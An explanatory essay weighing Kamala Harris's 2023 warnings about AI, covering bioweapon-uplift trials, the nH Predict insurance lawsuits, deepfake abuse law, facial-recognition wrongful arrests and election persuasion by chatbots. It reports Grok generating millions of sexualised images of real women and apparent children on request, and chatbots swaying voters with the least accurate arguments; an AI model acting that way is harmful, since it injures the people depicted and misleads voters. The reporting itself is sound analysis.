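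AI may have helped so little because the novices lacked manual skill, in which case better models might not change much, or because the models gave bad advice, in which case newer ones could help more. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reread the participants' conversations and notebooks for RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. They concentrated on one task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the physical work.

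The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as having asked for the right materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used the right materials with the right method. Of those, 12 succeeded, or 41%. Bad advice had therefore stopped many people before their manual skill mattered. The 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and they handle badly worded questions better. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, also cites work in which current models accurately guided a user through recovering a live human virus from synthetic DNA. A repeat of the trial would therefore probably find more uplift, but how much more is unknown.

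#### Safeguards and suspicious cases

The companies acted before this evidence was available. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections against biological misuse, and OpenAI did the same with ChatGPT Agent in July. Neither company had definitive evidence that its model could help a novice make a biological weapon, but they could not rule it out. The International AI Safety Report 2026 attributes this reasoning to several developers.

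Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that its 2025 models had clearly been too weak to give sophisticated users meaningful help with dangerous research, but that it could no longer give the same assurance about its current models. It therefore restricted a wide range of biological questions on its most recent models.

No one has publicly confirmed an attack with a biological weapon that AI helped to make. The same Anthropic report gives the most detailed account of suspicious use, describing five cases. Two involved research that could make viruses more dangerous, one concerned the family of viruses that includes smallpox, and two concerned toxins. The users had evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions, and some had disguised their work. But they were working scientists, and the company did not assert that they meant harm. It took the cases as evidence "not of the imminence of biological threats"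 but of risky research linked to states it is concerned about, whose scientists want to use American AI.

Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, that nobody could tell from the cases whether the work was connected to a weapons programme. He said all the pathogens were existing public health threats, and scientists might dodge restrictions simply to get the best tools for their careers.

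Harris said that AI-formulated weapons "could endanger the lives of millions". No such weapon is known to exist, but her warning is more plausible now than when she gave it.

#### The obstacles that remain

Sceptics argue that an attacker needs practised laboratory skill, equipment, materials and the wish to kill a great many people, as well as good answers from an AI. The trial by Hong and colleagues supports them on skill, since only nine of 153 people finished the core tasks. It did not test whether people could get the materials, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and everything in it.

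In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply that critics group together skills of very different difficulty. People, including high-school students, learn basic techniques in days or weeks. Expert judgement, such as working out why an experiment has failed in an unfamiliar way, takes years. Jia and colleagues grant that this is a real barrier, but they think the simplest routes to harm do not require such judgement. The trial partly supports them. More than half of the novices without AI managed to grow cells, a task the researchers had expected to be hard, but they had less success producing the virus.

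Their reply addresses skill but largely leaves out materials and intent. Those two obstacles matter most for the trained scientists in working institutions who worried Anthropic. These scientists already have the skill and often the materials, so the main protection is that very few of them want to cause a pandemic. AI does not change that, but it could increase the number of people able to act on such a wish. In a survey that Bettelheim and Owens report, 70% of more than 100 national security experts thought AI was already meaningfully raising the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or would within two to three years. They were most concerned about attackers with less skill.

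Forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* estimated that an outbreak caused by people would be about twice as likely if a future trial found a fivefold uplift. Such estimates call for caution, because the project's forecasters had expected 27% of the novices with AI to finish the core tasks in the 2025 trial, about five times the share who did.

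## The four present harms she named

Harris said in 2023 that AI was already causing these harms, so this claim is easier to check than her warning about bioweapons. She named no real people, and it is unclear which cases, if any, she had in mind. All four of her examples have parallels in court records, surveys and news reports, though some fit only loosely.

### Health cover

The closest case to Harris's example of the pensioner is a lawsuit over nH Predict, a program that estimates how much care an older patient will need after leaving hospital by comparing them with similar past patients. It belongs to naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group. The families of two patients who had died sued on 14 November 2023, 13 days after the London speech, and other patients and families joined the suit later. All the patients had Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the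 US government's health insurance for older people. UnitedHealth stopped paying for their care but kept them on their plans, so Harris's phrase "kicked off his healthcare plan" does not quite describe them. Some paid for the care themselves, others went without it, and the plaintiffs say in the suit that some became sicker or died.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) sets out the plaintiffs' allegations that UnitedHealth used the program in place of doctors and threatened to dismiss employees who departed from it. The plaintiffs also allege that the company knew the program was inaccurate because over 90% of appealed denials were reversed. Online posts turned this into a "90% error rate" and presented the lawsuit as new. Potter (2026) corrected them in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*.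 Even if the figure is right, it covers only appealed denials, which were probably the least justified.

UnitedHealth Group gives a different account in its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). It says nurses and therapists use nH Predict to plan for a patient's discharge and to help decide when to review whether a stay should continue. It also says that only doctors can refuse cover and that they do not rely on the program.

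No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2025 the judge dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He kept the two based on the insurance contract, which promised that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. At that stage he had to assume that the allegations were true. In March 2026 another judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (Elkins, 2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to represent all affected patients and sets a trial-ready date of about December 2027. Humana, another large insurer, faces a similar suit over the same program.

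*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that UnitedHealthcare denied 1.4% of requests for admission to a skilled nursing facility in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth handled them. The report also describes a patient for whom nH Predict projected 16.6 days of care. The patient's lawyer said the denial came on day 17.

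Federal inspectors also found a high rate of reversals. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of refusals for nursing facility care, and the insurers overturned the refusal in 95% of those appeals, or 97% when naviHealth had issued it. So out of every 100 refusals, about 17 were overturned on appeal and 82 were never appealed.

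Those reversals are hard to attribute to the algorithm, because UnitedHealth says its staff stopped using nH Predict for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the inspectors' sample. Insurers may also reverse a denial for reasons other than error. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) notes that an appeal that continues goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there can lower a plan's official quality rating. There is good evidence that insurers wrongly refuse care to older people, but much less evidence that an algorithm is the reason.

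### Deepfake abuse

An abuser no longer needs a real intimate photograph, so women who never posed for one have lost some protection. He can put an ordinary picture of a clothed woman into a "nudify" app, which generates a naked body to match, or use a face-swapping program to place her in a pornographic video. A partner has plenty of pictures and knows what she fears most. He also knows her family and her employer, and he can threaten to send them the images. The threat works even if he never sends them.

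Rebecca Umbach and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries. About 2.2% said they had been victims of sexual deepfakes, and 1.8% admitted to making, sharing or threatening to share them. In 2025, the child protection group Thorn found that 6% of Americans aged 13 to 20 had been targets. People can report only the images they know about, so the true figures may be higher. Neither survey shows how often the culprit was a partner, and there is no good estimate for the abuse Harris described.

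American law has changed more on this harm than on the other three. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed on 19 May 2025, made it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether the images are "authentic or synthetic" (Bushey and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *TAKE IT DOWN Act*). It also covers threats to publish them, as in Harris's example. In April 2026 an Ohio man who had used AI to make sexual images of women he was harassing pleaded guilty, in what prosecutors believed was the first conviction under the act. His case is close to Harris's example, though hers involved a partner.

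Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that host users' material have had to remove such images, and identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request (Inside Privacy, *The TAKE IT DOWN Act’s Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect*). Victims must sign the request, give contact details, help the platform find the image and state that they did not consent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer regulator, began enforcing the duty that day and opened a website for complaints about platforms that fail to act. Each violation can cost a company $53,088, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*.

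These rules help a woman whose images are already online, but they do little for one whose partner is still only threatening to post them, because there is nothing to remove and she may be too frightened to go to the police. Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026), a law firm's guide, notes that platforms must make reasonable efforts to find identical copies of a reported image, but that parts of the law remain uncertain. If an abuser crops or alters the picture, the duty might not cover it.

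#### The dispute over Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress women in photographs that other people had posted. Grok often did so and shared the result in a public reply. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

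Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok and owns X, said users who made illegal content would face the consequences, and accused his critics of looking for an excuse for censorship. X first limited image generation to paying customers and then, in mid-January, said it would stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothes. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations.

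The dispute exposed a gap in the American law, which covers people who publish images and platforms that host them but largely omits companies whose software makes them. The same company made and hosted Grok's images, so Musk's argument that the user alone was to blame was hard to defend. The law's removal duty also would not take effect for another four months. In May 2026 the FTC's chairman wrote to more than a dozen companies, including X, to remind them of it (FOX 11 Los Angeles, *FTC chairman urges companies to adhere with Take It Down Act* (2026)).

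### Wrongful arrest

Robert Williams fits Harris's third example well. Detroit police arrested him in January 2020 in front of his wife and young daughters, after facial recognition software wrongly matched him to blurry security pictures of a man stealing watches. They held him for 30 hours, according to Metro Times. Williams later said he had missed his youngest daughter losing her first tooth (MIRS, *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* (2024)). The word "imprisoned" better fits the case of Nijeer Parks, who spent ten days in a New Jersey jail in 2019 after a similar mistake.

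Harris also called the software "biased". The ACLU says in *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* that the software is substantially more likely to misidentify women and people of colour, and Williams is Black. NIST, the US standards agency, published tests in 2019 that support the ACLU's claim. Many programs produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones, though some of the best showed almost no difference. Bias therefore probably contributes to such arrests, but a single false match cannot prove it.

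In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000 in a settlement, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. Under the settlement, which binds only Detroit, the city's police may no longer arrest someone on a face match alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. They also agreed to re-examine cases from 2017 to 2023 in which they had used the software.

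In January 2025, The Washington Post counted at least eight wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States, and others have become known since. Several were in Detroit, including the arrest of a woman who was eight months pregnant. The true number is probably higher, because police do not always tell suspects that software identified them, and no national agency keeps count.

### Disinformation

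In January 2024, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a phone call in which a clone of Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. The Federal Communications Commission fined the political consultant responsible $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

Harris became a target herself that July. A YouTuber used a clone of her voice to parody her first campaign advertisement, making her appear to call herself "the ultimate diversity hire". He had labelled the video as a parody, but Musk shared it without the label, and it drew more than 100 million views. California responded with two laws against deceptive election deepfakes. The YouTuber sued, and by the end of August 2025 a federal judge had struck down both.

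Researchers found little sign that AI changed any election result in 2024, despite the attention these cases received. The Alan Turing Institute in London identified only 27 AI-made items that went viral during the British, French and European elections. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes from around the world. Half were not meant to deceive, and the makers of the rest could have produced something similar cheaply without AI.

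Harris, however, worried that people would be unable to tell fact from fiction, which can happen even if no fake fools anyone. In August 2024 Donald Trump falsely claimed that a real photograph of the crowd at one of her rallies was AI-generated. A count of deepfakes would not include this kind of damage, and vote counts probably wouldn't show it either.

Chatbots may be a greater danger than fake pictures. In experiments published in December 2025, researchers had people discuss an election with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. They tested more than 2,300 Americans two months before the 2024 election (AIhub, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026)). After about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale (Bailey and Torres, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (2025)).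 That was roughly four times the effect of a television advertisement (Myers and Rosenbluth, *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find*). In Canada and Poland, the shift was about 10 points.

Those points measure opinions of a candidate, not votes. The political scientist Lisa Argyle told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that the chatbot made people warmer towards the other side's candidate without changing their view of their own candidate. A companion study with almost 77,000 people in Britain tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues. Arguments packed with information persuaded best, but the most persuasive ones tended to be the least accurate (LSE, *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025)). These findings are closer to what Harris feared than anything that happened in 2024, though so far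 they come from experiments.

### Whether AI made these harms worse

One objection to Harris's list is that it blames a new technology for old human failings. Insurers refused claims, abusers made threats, witnesses identified the wrong man and campaigns lied long before AI. The usual reply is that AI lets people do more harm with less effort and makes it harder for victims to appeal successfully.

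The evidence for that reply is strongest on deepfake abuse. Faking a convincing nude no longer takes skill or hours of work. Nobody with photo-editing software could have matched Grok's output over those 11 days. Victims also have a harder time fighting back, because they must find each image before they can ask anyone to remove it.

The objection is stronger for health insurance. Humana's refusals for long-term hospitals rose by 54% between 2020 and 2022, after it had trained its human reviewers to handle and explain refusals, and the Senate staff found no clear evidence of how far Humana used automation. Their report does contain one sign that software can increase refusals even when people make the decisions. When UnitedHealthcare tested a model for sorting requests, reviewers worked faster and refused more. The company said they were catching evidence they had previously missed.

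Appeals are a problem here too, but the algorithm may not be the cause. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth answered successful appeals with new denials until patients gave up. If so, the company chose to do this and could do it without any software. The complaint also relied on a figure, according to Healthcare Dive, that people appeal 0.2% of denials, whereas federal inspectors found a rate of 18% for nursing facilities.

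The numbers do not show that AI has made the problem of wrongful arrests worse. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to most of the American convictions that DNA evidence later overturned, and the known false face matches are few by comparison. People also failed at every step in Williams's case, and his lawsuit accused the detective of misleading the judge who approved the arrest by leaving out important facts. But the software adds its own risk. It searches a huge collection of photographs for the face most like the suspect's, so it can pick out an innocent man who was nowhere near the crime but closely resembles the culprit. A witness may well then pick his picture from a line-up, which will look to the police like independent confirmation.

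Kapoor and Narayanan's findings on disinformation support the objection for 2024. The chatbot experiments count against it, because no campaign could afford to have a well-informed person argue with every voter, but software could do it cheaply. A campaign would still have to persuade voters to spend six minutes talking to its chatbot.
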